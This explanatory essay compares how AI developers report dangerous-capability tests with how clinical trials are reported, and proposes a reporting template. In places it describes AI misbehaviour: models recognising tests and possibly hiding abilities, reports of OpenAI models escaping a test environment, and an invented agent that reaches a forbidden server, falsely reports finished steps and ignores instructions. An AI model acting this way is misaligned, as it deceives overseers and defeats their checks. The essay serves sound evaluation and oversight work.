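OpenAI sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. According to an OpenAI post on its response to such capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

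This definition predates GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI could not have written it to suit the results. But it leaves much to judgement because it doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how often the model has to succeed, much like registering "blood pressure" as an outcome without a metric. OpenAI used this freedom cautiously here, writing that its preliminary tests were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. AISI later said that its own results supported the rating for both Astra models.

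OpenAI's figures vary in how much a reader can check. In its account of how it prepared GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't give the number of requests beside the percentages. If there were 200, the margin of error on 91.5% would be about 4 points, and with 2,000 it would be about 1 point. That difference matters little for an improvement this large, but it would matter for a gain of 3 points. The OpenAI system card does give a sample size for a simulation of how well the model respects limits on its authority, which covered more than 54,000 internal tasks.

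Irregular, a company that tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, gives counts in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) in a set called FrontierCyber, compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular used three sets of tests and reports this one first, where the model improved most. That order is reasonable if readers also get the other two results.

The choice of test can matter even more than the number of attempts. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on noze's company blog, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. A developer could have published only the higher score to advertise the model, or only the lower one to reassure regulators. The blog took the comparison from OpenAI's own method, so in this case OpenAI supplied the lower score too.

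### Anthropic's report and an estimate of just under two

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length, in numbered claims, that the company's models pose a low risk. A section on the limits of this argument acknowledges, among other things, that the models may have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. The report also covers an unreleased model, which SB 53 would have let Anthropic leave out of a public report.

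Two of its opening sections describe changes to the company's thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Both appear in the table of contents, which makes them much easier to find than a changed outcome in the history of a trial record. Readers also need the date of each change to tell whether the company revised the threshold before or after testing the model, since a later revision may have been made to fit the result.

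Anthropic disclosed a serious failure in the same report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, for eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models. The 133 million in the headline is the total number of these conversations, not the number of dangerous ones.

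Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to show differences between them. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on estimates of how much AI was speeding up its work.

In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. From numbers in the private version,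 METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" is as true of 1.1 as it is of 1.97. The wording presented an uncertain estimate next to a boundary as a plain statement that the company had not reached it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

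METR then made its own estimate and reported the uncertainty much more fully. It used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

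As Brinsa points out, the confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models. A reader who saw only the interval would have thought 1.1 very unlikely. HHS doesn't ask trial sponsors to report how their results change under other analyses, so METR reported more here than the 2016 rule requires.

### A missing answer counted as "no"

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, and found that its summary of a survey had counted an unanswered question as a negative response. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of Claude Opus 4.6 as part of its case that the model could not automate research, and one person had left the question blank. Analysts of clinical trials face a similar problem with missing data when participants drop out.

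A single answer can change the result of a small survey. METR also criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options, and concluded that the report's evidence did not support a finding of very low risk. It still agreed with the finding, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. The finding was probably right, but the February report did not give readers good reason to believe it.

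An outsider found the error by comparing the summary with the underlying responses, and could not have found it from the summary alone.

### METR's October review

The most detailed public check of Anthropic's published account against the evidence behind it is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review, written for METR, assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, was low as of July.

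Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. But they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher.

The public version lacked examples that bear on how well Anthropic monitors its models. Jurkovic and colleagues, who saw those examples, thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader could not have guessed from the omission that the missing details were unfavourable, as with journal articles that leave out serious adverse events. Anthropic may have had a good reason for leaving them out, since describing what its monitoring misses could help someone evade it.

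The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called the exercise relatively lightweight, so they could find what Anthropic had removed from the public version but not what it had left out of both versions.

Reviewers had found a smaller gap earlier in the year. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and received a version with five passages that the company had cut from the public one. Even a count of the cuts is useful, because readers may otherwise not know that anything is missing.

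### Who decides what outside evaluators publish

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review and to remove any part of the text. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced new ones that month in *An update on independent evaluators*. Under the new terms, six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

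OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each examine an agreed subject inside the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The public does not necessarily see more evidence when a developer has no veto over what reviewers publish. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company could redact any non-public information from their report. METR freely published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Nothing was removed from the earlier October review, which was subject to a veto.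 This is probably because the October reviewers discussed a report that Anthropic had already written for outsiders, whereas METR's team had seen internal research data.

Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Drug companies made a similar argument against posting results for unapproved products. Anthropic's argument is stronger than theirs for evidence about how it trains its models, but it would be much weaker for how many times someone ran a test.

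METR did keep the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on what was removed, a right that readers of redacted trial protocols lack. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report*, a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, included a shorter statement that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

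Such a statement shows readers how much they are taking on trust, but it can't replace the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders should not have to rely on evaluators' judgement about difficult scientific questions. She considers companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that others can judge the evaluators. She concedes that some redaction is unavoidable and that her own team did not share the prompts it used in one investigation.

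### Twenty-seven versions and one score

Readers can usually see where text has been redacted, but not whether a developer has picked the best of several results. The best-known evidence that AI companies pick results this way comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that companies like to advertise.

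Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model on the site and withhold the low scores. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, through luck alone. The same arithmetic applies to a trial sponsor that measures 27 outcomes and reports only the best.

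The ranking's operators replied that a company does not treat another unfairly by choosing to submit more versions for testing. That may be a good answer to a competitor, but it doesn't help readers who don't know how many versions a company tried. New votes on the released model would gradually correct a lucky score, provided the earlier votes did not count towards it.

This is only indirect evidence about dangerous-capability tests, because companies want to top a popularity ranking but may want a low score on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge. The study establishes that large developers run many private tests of a model before release, so they could select either high or low results to report. It doesn't show that any of them has done so in a risk report.

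### STREAM, a checklist for biological and chemical tests

For dangerous-capability tests, the closest equivalent to the CONSORT guidelines is STREAM. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and includes a three-page template for developers to fill in.

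Under STREAM, developers should explain what a test measures, how it relates to a real threat, how they graded the answers, and which version of the model they tested. They should describe how they elicited the model's capabilities and report the score with its uncertainty. If they have a human baseline, they should compare the score with it, because 60% on a biology test means little unless readers know whether experts score 40% or 90%. They should also explain how the results led to their conclusion about risk.

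These items address several weaknesses in the summaries above. A developer following STREAM would have to indicate how precise a refusal rate or test score is, and give a number alongside "not yet by a factor of 2". But STREAM was written for chemical and biological benchmarks, so it fits a hacking test such as Zero Energy less well and barely fits a survey of a company's own staff.

STREAM is also voluntary. CONSORT's advice on harms has had limited effect even though journal editors can refuse articles that ignore it, and AI developers publish on their own websites, where no journal editor can refuse what they write. Developers could use STREAM for tests with reassuring results and report the others however they liked, unless a law or an agreement with their evaluators required them to use it for every test.

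## A reporting template for dangerous-capability tests

A developer could report a dangerous-capability test much as sponsors report a clinical trial, with a separate table for each part of the results. The template below adapts the trial fields that HHS requires and adds items from published proposals on AI testing. No regulator or developer uses this template, and nobody has tested whether it would reduce selective reporting.

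| Trial field | Field for an AI test | Selective practice it would expose | Evidence from trials | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant flow | Runs started, completed and excluded, with reasons | Dropping inconvenient runs | Moderate | Direct |
| Baseline characteristics | Model version and safeguards | Testing a different model from the one released | Weak | Needs redesign |
| None | Tools, elicitation, computing budget, signs that the model recognised the test | Getting a low score through lack of effort | None | No counterpart |
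| Outcome measures | Measure, metric, aggregation and threshold, registered before testing | Choosing the score or threshold afterwards | Strong that sponsors switch outcomes, weak that registration stops them | Direct |
| Outcome type | "Post hoc" label on later additions | Presenting a late idea as the original plan | Weak | Direct |
| Serious adverse events and deaths | All severe incidents, whatever their cause | Leaving out incidents blamed on the setup | Strong | Needs redesign |
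| Other adverse events | Minor incidents above a capped threshold | Choosing which incidents to list | Strong | Needs redesign |
| Time frame and collection approach | How testers looked for incidents | Finding little by looking little | Moderate | Direct |
| Agreements with investigators | Outside evaluators' terms | Hiding a veto or a delay | Weak | Direct |
| Protocol and analysis plan | Test plan with marked redactions | Changing the method unnoticed | Moderate | Needs redesign |

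The ratings describe how well studies of clinical trials support each field. A field that works for trials may still fail for AI tests. Some trial fields, such as age, sex and race, have no use in an AI test.

### Proposals to register AI tests

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal for registering AI tests. It divides a test into six phases: setting goals, designing the test, planning the project, collecting data, analysing them and drawing conclusions. Evaluators register their plan before collecting data, and at the end add a report explaining any departures from it. They can make the plan public or show it only to a trusted third party.

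Carro and colleagues argue partly from medicine, where drug developers had similar reasons to report flattering results. They say that registration tends to reduce false positives. Audits of trials support this only in part, because they show that registration exposes changes to outcome measures but not that it prevents them.

The idea is older than PREP-Eval. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* proposed that people who train predictive models answer a list of questions before looking for patterns in their data. They would not have to commit to one type of model, which could be needlessly restrictive. Carro and colleagues report that RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) recommends registration as a gold standard, and that AISI already registers tests, partly to speed up its work.

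*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors of AI companies register their questions, metrics and criteria for success before they know the results. In the STREAM checklist, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what result would have proved their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered this in advance.

Few testers seem to have taken this advice. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In their records, the field for a link to a registered plan was empty for every benchmark. They filled in the records mostly from existing databases, so they would have missed any plan that testers kept private.

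Time may be one obstacle, because developers often hurry to test models and write up the results before a commercial release. Carro and colleagues do not recommend their protocol for tests on very short timelines. A short form with fixed fields would be easier to complete than a full research plan.

### Runs that start and runs that finish

Suppose a developer tests whether an AI agent can break into a simulated company network. It registers a threshold of 20% success, at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. The testers start 120 runs, of which 108 finish and 23 succeed. The flow table might look like this:

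| Row | Runs |
|---|---|
| Started | 120 |
| Completed | 108 |
| Not completed | 12 |
| Infrastructure failure | 7 |
| Stopped by staff after a severe incident | 3 |
| Stopped by staff for another reason | 2 |
| Completed but excluded from the analysis | 0 |

The agent succeeded in 23 of the 120 runs started (19.2%) and 23 of the 108 runs finished (21.3%), so whether the model crosses the threshold depends on the denominator. If the developer had registered only "20% success", it could accurately report either figure after seeing the results.

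Trial sponsors face the same choice when participants drop out. For them, counting a dropout as unchanged is cautious because it makes the drug look less effective. In a dangerous-capability test, counting an unfinished run as a failure makes the model look safer, so the cautious assumption is that the run would have succeeded.

The most cautious assumption, though an extreme one, is that all 12 unfinished runs would have succeeded, which gives 35 out of 120, or 29.2%. A single success among them would have brought the total to 24 out of 120, exactly 20%. If the unfinished runs were as likely to succeed as the others, the chance of at least one success was about 94%. So 21.3% is the better estimate, and the developer should act as though the model had reached the threshold.

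The last row of the table covers completed runs that the testers decide not to count, for example because the agent found a password someone had left in a file by mistake. If they excluded three successful runs for this reason, 20 of the remaining 105 completed runs would be successes, or 19.0%. The exclusion may be fair, but readers should be able to see that it moved the result below 20%.

The plan also has to define "completed". A run in which the agent runs out of time is a failure and should count as completed. If 30 of the 85 unsuccessful runs ended this way and the testers counted them as unfinished, the success rate among completed runs would rise to 23 out of 78, or 29.5%. A developer that wanted to advertise its model's ability would have reason to count them that way.

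A flow table for one test doesn't show whether the developer ran the whole test several times. Suppose the threshold is 20% and the true success rate is 23%. A test of 120 runs would still give a result below the threshold about 19% of the time. A developer that ran three such tests and published only the lowest result would have nearly an even chance of reporting a figure below the threshold.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for checking whether AI research agents have made real discoveries, requires evaluators to set a limit in advance on the total risk of a false result. Every audit they start uses up part of that limit, even if they never finish it. A simpler version for the template would be to require a count of all the tests started on the same model for the same capability.

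The evidence for the flow table is moderate. It rests largely on the fact that the counts won't add up if a run is missing, and on the finding that trial sponsors report required counts far more reliably than optional ones. Developers should therefore have to report how many runs went unfinished for each reason, and these counts should add up to the total number of unfinished runs.

### The model and the effort behind the score

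In a trial, the baseline table describes the people. In an AI test, the corresponding table has to describe the model and the conditions in which it worked:

| Field | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Release candidate 3, tested 9 to 20 February |
| Changes between test and release | None |
| Safeguards | Cyber safeguards off |
| Tools | Command line and standard hacking tools, internet access blocked |
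| Elicitation | Five prompts tried on practice networks, best one used |
| Computing budget | Up to 24 hours and $300 per run |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | Found in 14 of 120 transcripts |

Readers can use the model's version and safeguards to judge whether the tested model resembles the one available to them, much as doctors can use participants' age and sex to judge whether they resemble their own patients. A test with the safeguards on may show that the safeguards work, but it gives little evidence of what the model could do if someone got around them.

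Elicitation and computing budget have no counterpart in a trial's baseline table, because a model's test results depend on how hard the testers try to make it succeed, unlike a drug's. Developers should report how many prompts and setups they tried, and whether they chose among them using practice tasks or the test itself. A developer that tried five setups on the test would have to list all five in the table, even if it had published only the lowest score.

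Signs that a model recognised the test also have no close equivalent in clinical trials. Participants in a blinded trial don't know which treatment they are receiving, but they know they are in a trial. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from one that treats the task as real. Reuel and colleagues list such awareness among the subjects evaluators should address before running a test. The entry can only give a minimum for how often the model recognised the test, since a model may do so without writing anything that reveals it.

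Public guidance already covers some of these fields. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes guidance from an international network of government institutes on recording the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods. Developers often leave such details out. Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases in which both the developer and an outside party had reported a model's result on the same benchmark. They checked whether the reports gave two basic settings: the one that controls randomness and the maximum answer length. On average, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of this information and the developers supplied none.

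This shows that the information is often missing, but not that anyone left it out to improve a result. Clinical trials offer little more evidence on this. Baseline tables can reveal a changed population, but the studies of trial reporting barely tested whether the tables deter sponsors from changing it.

### Models that change during testing

One objection to registering a test is that the model may change before the test ends, while a drug's formula usually stays the same throughout a trial. A plan that names one version may be out of date within a week.

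*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a way around this. Its researchers tried their method on 14 existing models from four companies, then registered it on 25 March 2026. They could not name future models, so they registered a rule for choosing them. The rule covered mid-tier conversational models that the same companies released after that date, with exclusions such as smaller "mini" versions. Six models qualified. The researchers used the first, Grok 4.20, for the main test of the registered hypothesis and labelled their analyses of the other five exploratory.

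A developer could likewise register that its main result will come from the version it proposes to release. It could still test earlier versions if it labelled those results exploratory. Carro and colleagues suggest a similar division between tests that track progress during development and tests of the finished model.

If the version changes partway through a test, each version needs its own column, like an arm in a trial. Suppose the 120 runs had covered two versions, and the agent had succeeded in 16 of 70 runs with the older one (22.9%) and 7 of 50 with the newer one (14.0%). The combined rate of 19.2% would match neither version's rate. The difference between the versions could easily be due to chance, but readers could judge that from the separate counts.

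A developer might make the model more capable with further training after the last test and still publish the old results. The field for changes between test and release would reveal this only if the developer filled it in honestly. Deciding how large a change should require a new test takes judgement, and trial rules don't help with that.

### A threshold with a date

Trial sponsors can keep their options open by registering something as vague as "blood pressure". A developer can do the same with "hacking ability":

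| Detail | Vague entry | Specific entry |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Hacking ability | Agent gains administrator control of the simulated network |
| Metric | Not stated | Success or failure within 24 hours |
| Aggregation | Not stated | Successes as a share of completed runs |
| Threshold | 20% success | 20% or more |

With the specific entry, the result is 21.3% and the model reaches the threshold. The developer would still have to report both denominators, because staff can change the number of completed runs by stopping some early. The words "or more" also matter, because with one more success and no unfinished runs, the result would have been exactly 20%.

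The developer should also register how it will treat uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 27% for runs started and 14% to 30% for runs finished. Both include 20%, so 120 runs can't show whether the true rate is above or below the threshold.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* requires anyone claiming an improvement to show that the lower end of the confidence interval reaches a minimum gain the evaluators registered beforehand. Conversely, a developer claiming that a model is safe should show that the upper end of the interval lies below the danger threshold. In the invented test, the developer could make that claim only if the agent succeeded in 15 or fewer of 120 runs.

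Even a precise percentage can be uninformative if the developer doesn't explain what it means outside the test. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends stating the harmful outcome, who might cause it, what tools they already have, and which obstacle the model would remove. For the invented test, the developer might write that the threshold concerns criminals without expert training who can already buy standard hacking tools. If they could break into the same network in 18% of attempts without the model, a result of 21.3% would be much less worrying than if they almost always failed without it.

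Audits of clinical trials provide strong evidence that people change outcomes after registering them. In AI testing, readers often cannot even find out what result would have counted as a pass. The funding proposal *PRML* reports that a reader could work out the rule for passing in only three of 29 case studies from a Singapore programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. The count comes from the developer of a registration tool, who has a product to promote, and the programme covers AI assurance in general, not just dangerous capabilities.

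### Tests invented after a surprise

Another objection is that some of the most important tests can't be in the plan. Testers reading the transcripts may notice that the agent created a false identity to get past a security check, which nobody had thought to test for. If registration made them ignore it, the public would be worse off.

HHS already lets sponsors report unplanned outcomes on the trial form with the label "post hoc". Carro and colleagues likewise accept exploratory work and departures from the plan, as long as evaluators disclose and explain them. In the invented case, the testers could run 40 new trials of the agent's use of false identities, publish the result as post hoc, and register the same test for the next version to check whether the finding was a fluke.

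Reporting post hoc results is voluntary in a trial record. Copying that rule would let a developer run ten unplanned tests and publish only the two most reassuring. The template should therefore include the number of unplanned tests run and the results of every one that suggests a danger or supports the developer's conclusion about risk.

Reassuring and alarming post hoc results also deserve different treatment. If a model's score on a planned test crosses the threshold, a lower score on a new test is weak evidence of safety, because the developer had a reason to look for a reassuring result. An unplanned test that suggests a danger should prompt caution and a proper follow-up, even though it may be a false alarm.

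This label should also apply to analyses, unlike the one in the 2016 rule. If a developer decides after the test to divide by runs started, it should have to label the resulting 19.2% as post hoc.

### Severe incidents, whatever the supposed cause

A dangerous-capability test can itself cause harm. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A summary that gave only the models' scores on the planned tasks would omit this incident, which matters more than the scores.

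The template would include every severe incident during a test, even if the developer blamed it on a faulty network setting or an ambiguous instruction. Trial sponsors must likewise report serious adverse events whatever their cause. A setup error may help explain how an agent got out of the test environment, but readers still need to know what the agent did next.

In the invented test, internet access was supposed to be blocked, but in three runs the agent reached a real server outside the test network. The developer's entries might be:

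| Incident | Severity | Runs affected | Runs examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent accessed a real outside server | Severe | 3 | 120 |
| Agent falsely reported completing a step | Minor | 9 | 120 |
| Agent used a tool after an instruction not to | Minor | 4 | 120 |

The three severe incidents match the three runs in the flow table that staff stopped for this reason. If the incident table listed only two, readers would know that something was missing.

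This part of the template has the strongest evidence, because posted trial records include many serious adverse events that journal articles omit, and sponsors almost always fill in the compulsory table for deaths.

The definition of a severe incident needs redesign, however. A death is easy to recognise, but testers could disagree about whether scanning an outside server without entering it counts as severe. A workable definition might cover unauthorised access to real systems, harm to people or property, and attempts to disable monitoring. It could also cover events that would have led to one of these if staff had not stepped in, much as HHS's definition does for some medical events. Trial sponsors that use their own definition of an adverse event have to describe how it differs from the legal one, and developers could do the same.

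### A cap for minor incidents

An agent may make hundreds of minor mistakes in a long run, and a full list would be hard to read. Developers could therefore leave out kinds of minor mistake that fall below a frequency threshold, as trial sponsors do. The same threshold should apply to every kind, so that developers can't choose which ones to show.

The 5% trial maximum is too high. In 120 runs, it would let a developer omit any minor incident that occurred in six runs or fewer, including the agent ignoring an instruction about a tool, which happened in four. With a 1% maximum, the developer could omit only minor incidents that occurred in a single run. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues' work on drug trials is good evidence that the choice of threshold matters, but it doesn't show that 1% is the right maximum.

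The usual argument for a high threshold is that listing rare events takes work. That argument may be weaker for AI tests, because software can record an agent's actions automatically. Someone still has to decide which actions count as incidents and which descriptions to group together. Otherwise, a developer could split one kind of deception into several that each fall below the threshold, much as a sponsor can list dizziness, vertigo and light-headedness separately.

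Developers would also have to state how they looked for incidents. If staff read only 30 of the 120 transcripts and found three false reports, the rate is 3 out of 30, or 10%, not 3 out of 120. A developer that used another AI model to search all the transcripts should name the model, list what it searched for and say how often people checked its answers. The trial labels "systematic" and "non-systematic" would work here with little change, although a short description of the search would be more informative.

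### Who controls what outside evaluators publish

On the HHS results form, the responsible party states whether the principal investigator works for the sponsor. If not, the responsible party must disclose whether any agreement limits the investigator's freedom to discuss or publish the results after the primary completion date. The form also has optional categories for these restrictions, including one for sponsors that can review a text and delay its release for up to 60 days but can't require changes, and another for delays of 61 to 180 days.

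This field would work for AI testing almost unchanged. For the invented test, it might read: "An outside company conducted 40 of the 120 runs. The developer paid for the work and may redact confidential information and delay publication by 30 days, but has no veto."

The trial field shows that a restriction exists but not whether the sponsor used it. Developers should disclose both, because in the recent reviews of Anthropic, the company's power over a review was a poor guide to how much it removed. The template should therefore include whether the developer cut or delayed anything, and whether the evaluators' conclusions depend on what it cut.

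The evidence for this field is weak because the studies of trial reporting did not test whether disclosing these agreements changes what sponsors let investigators publish. The field is still worth including because it takes little effort to fill in and is hard to answer evasively.

### Dangerous detail in the test plan

The developer would deposit its test plan before the first run so that readers could compare the final wording with the original. Trial sponsors, by contrast, don't have to file the full protocol until they submit results. The most serious objection to early deposit is that a detailed plan for testing whether a model can help make a weapon might itself help someone make one.

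Trial rules allow something similar. Sponsors can redact trade secrets from a protocol. In extraordinary circumstances, to protect public health or national security, they can also ask HHS to waive a requirement. The sponsor must name the requirement, explain why it needs the waiver, and still meet the other requirements. Under the same principle, a developer could withhold a dangerous passage and publish the rest of the plan.

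McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave hazardous details out of a public report and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which provides a statement for the report. In the template, developers would mark each redaction with its length and reason, such as "half a page, instructions for making a toxin". The third party would confirm that the reason was true and that the published description of the test was fair.

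Developers should not be able to redact the number of runs, the reasons for exclusions, the dates, the model version or the threshold. Nobody could learn how to make a weapon from these details. Publishing a high success rate could still do harm, because criminals would learn which model to use. In that case, a developer might delay publishing the rate until it had fixed the safeguards, provided it gave an end date for the delay.

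A developer can keep its test plan secret and still prove later that the plan existed by a certain date. The tool described in *PRML* turns a short file containing the threshold and other details into a string of characters called a hash, and an independent service records when it received the hash. Any change to the file would produce a different hash, so when the developer later reveals the file, anyone can check that it is the same one. *PRML* states that the tool shows the threshold came before the result, but not that the result is correct, and that it can't yet link the file to evidence from the test.

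With only a timestamp, a developer could also file ten plans, with thresholds from 5% to 50%, and later reveal only the one that suited the result. To prevent this, whoever received the plans would need to publish how many the developer had filed for each test. AI testing has no equivalent of ClinicalTrials.gov, and Carro and colleagues leave open which institution should maintain a registry. Until one exists, a developer could deposit its plans with an outside evaluator that has the right to publish the number filed.
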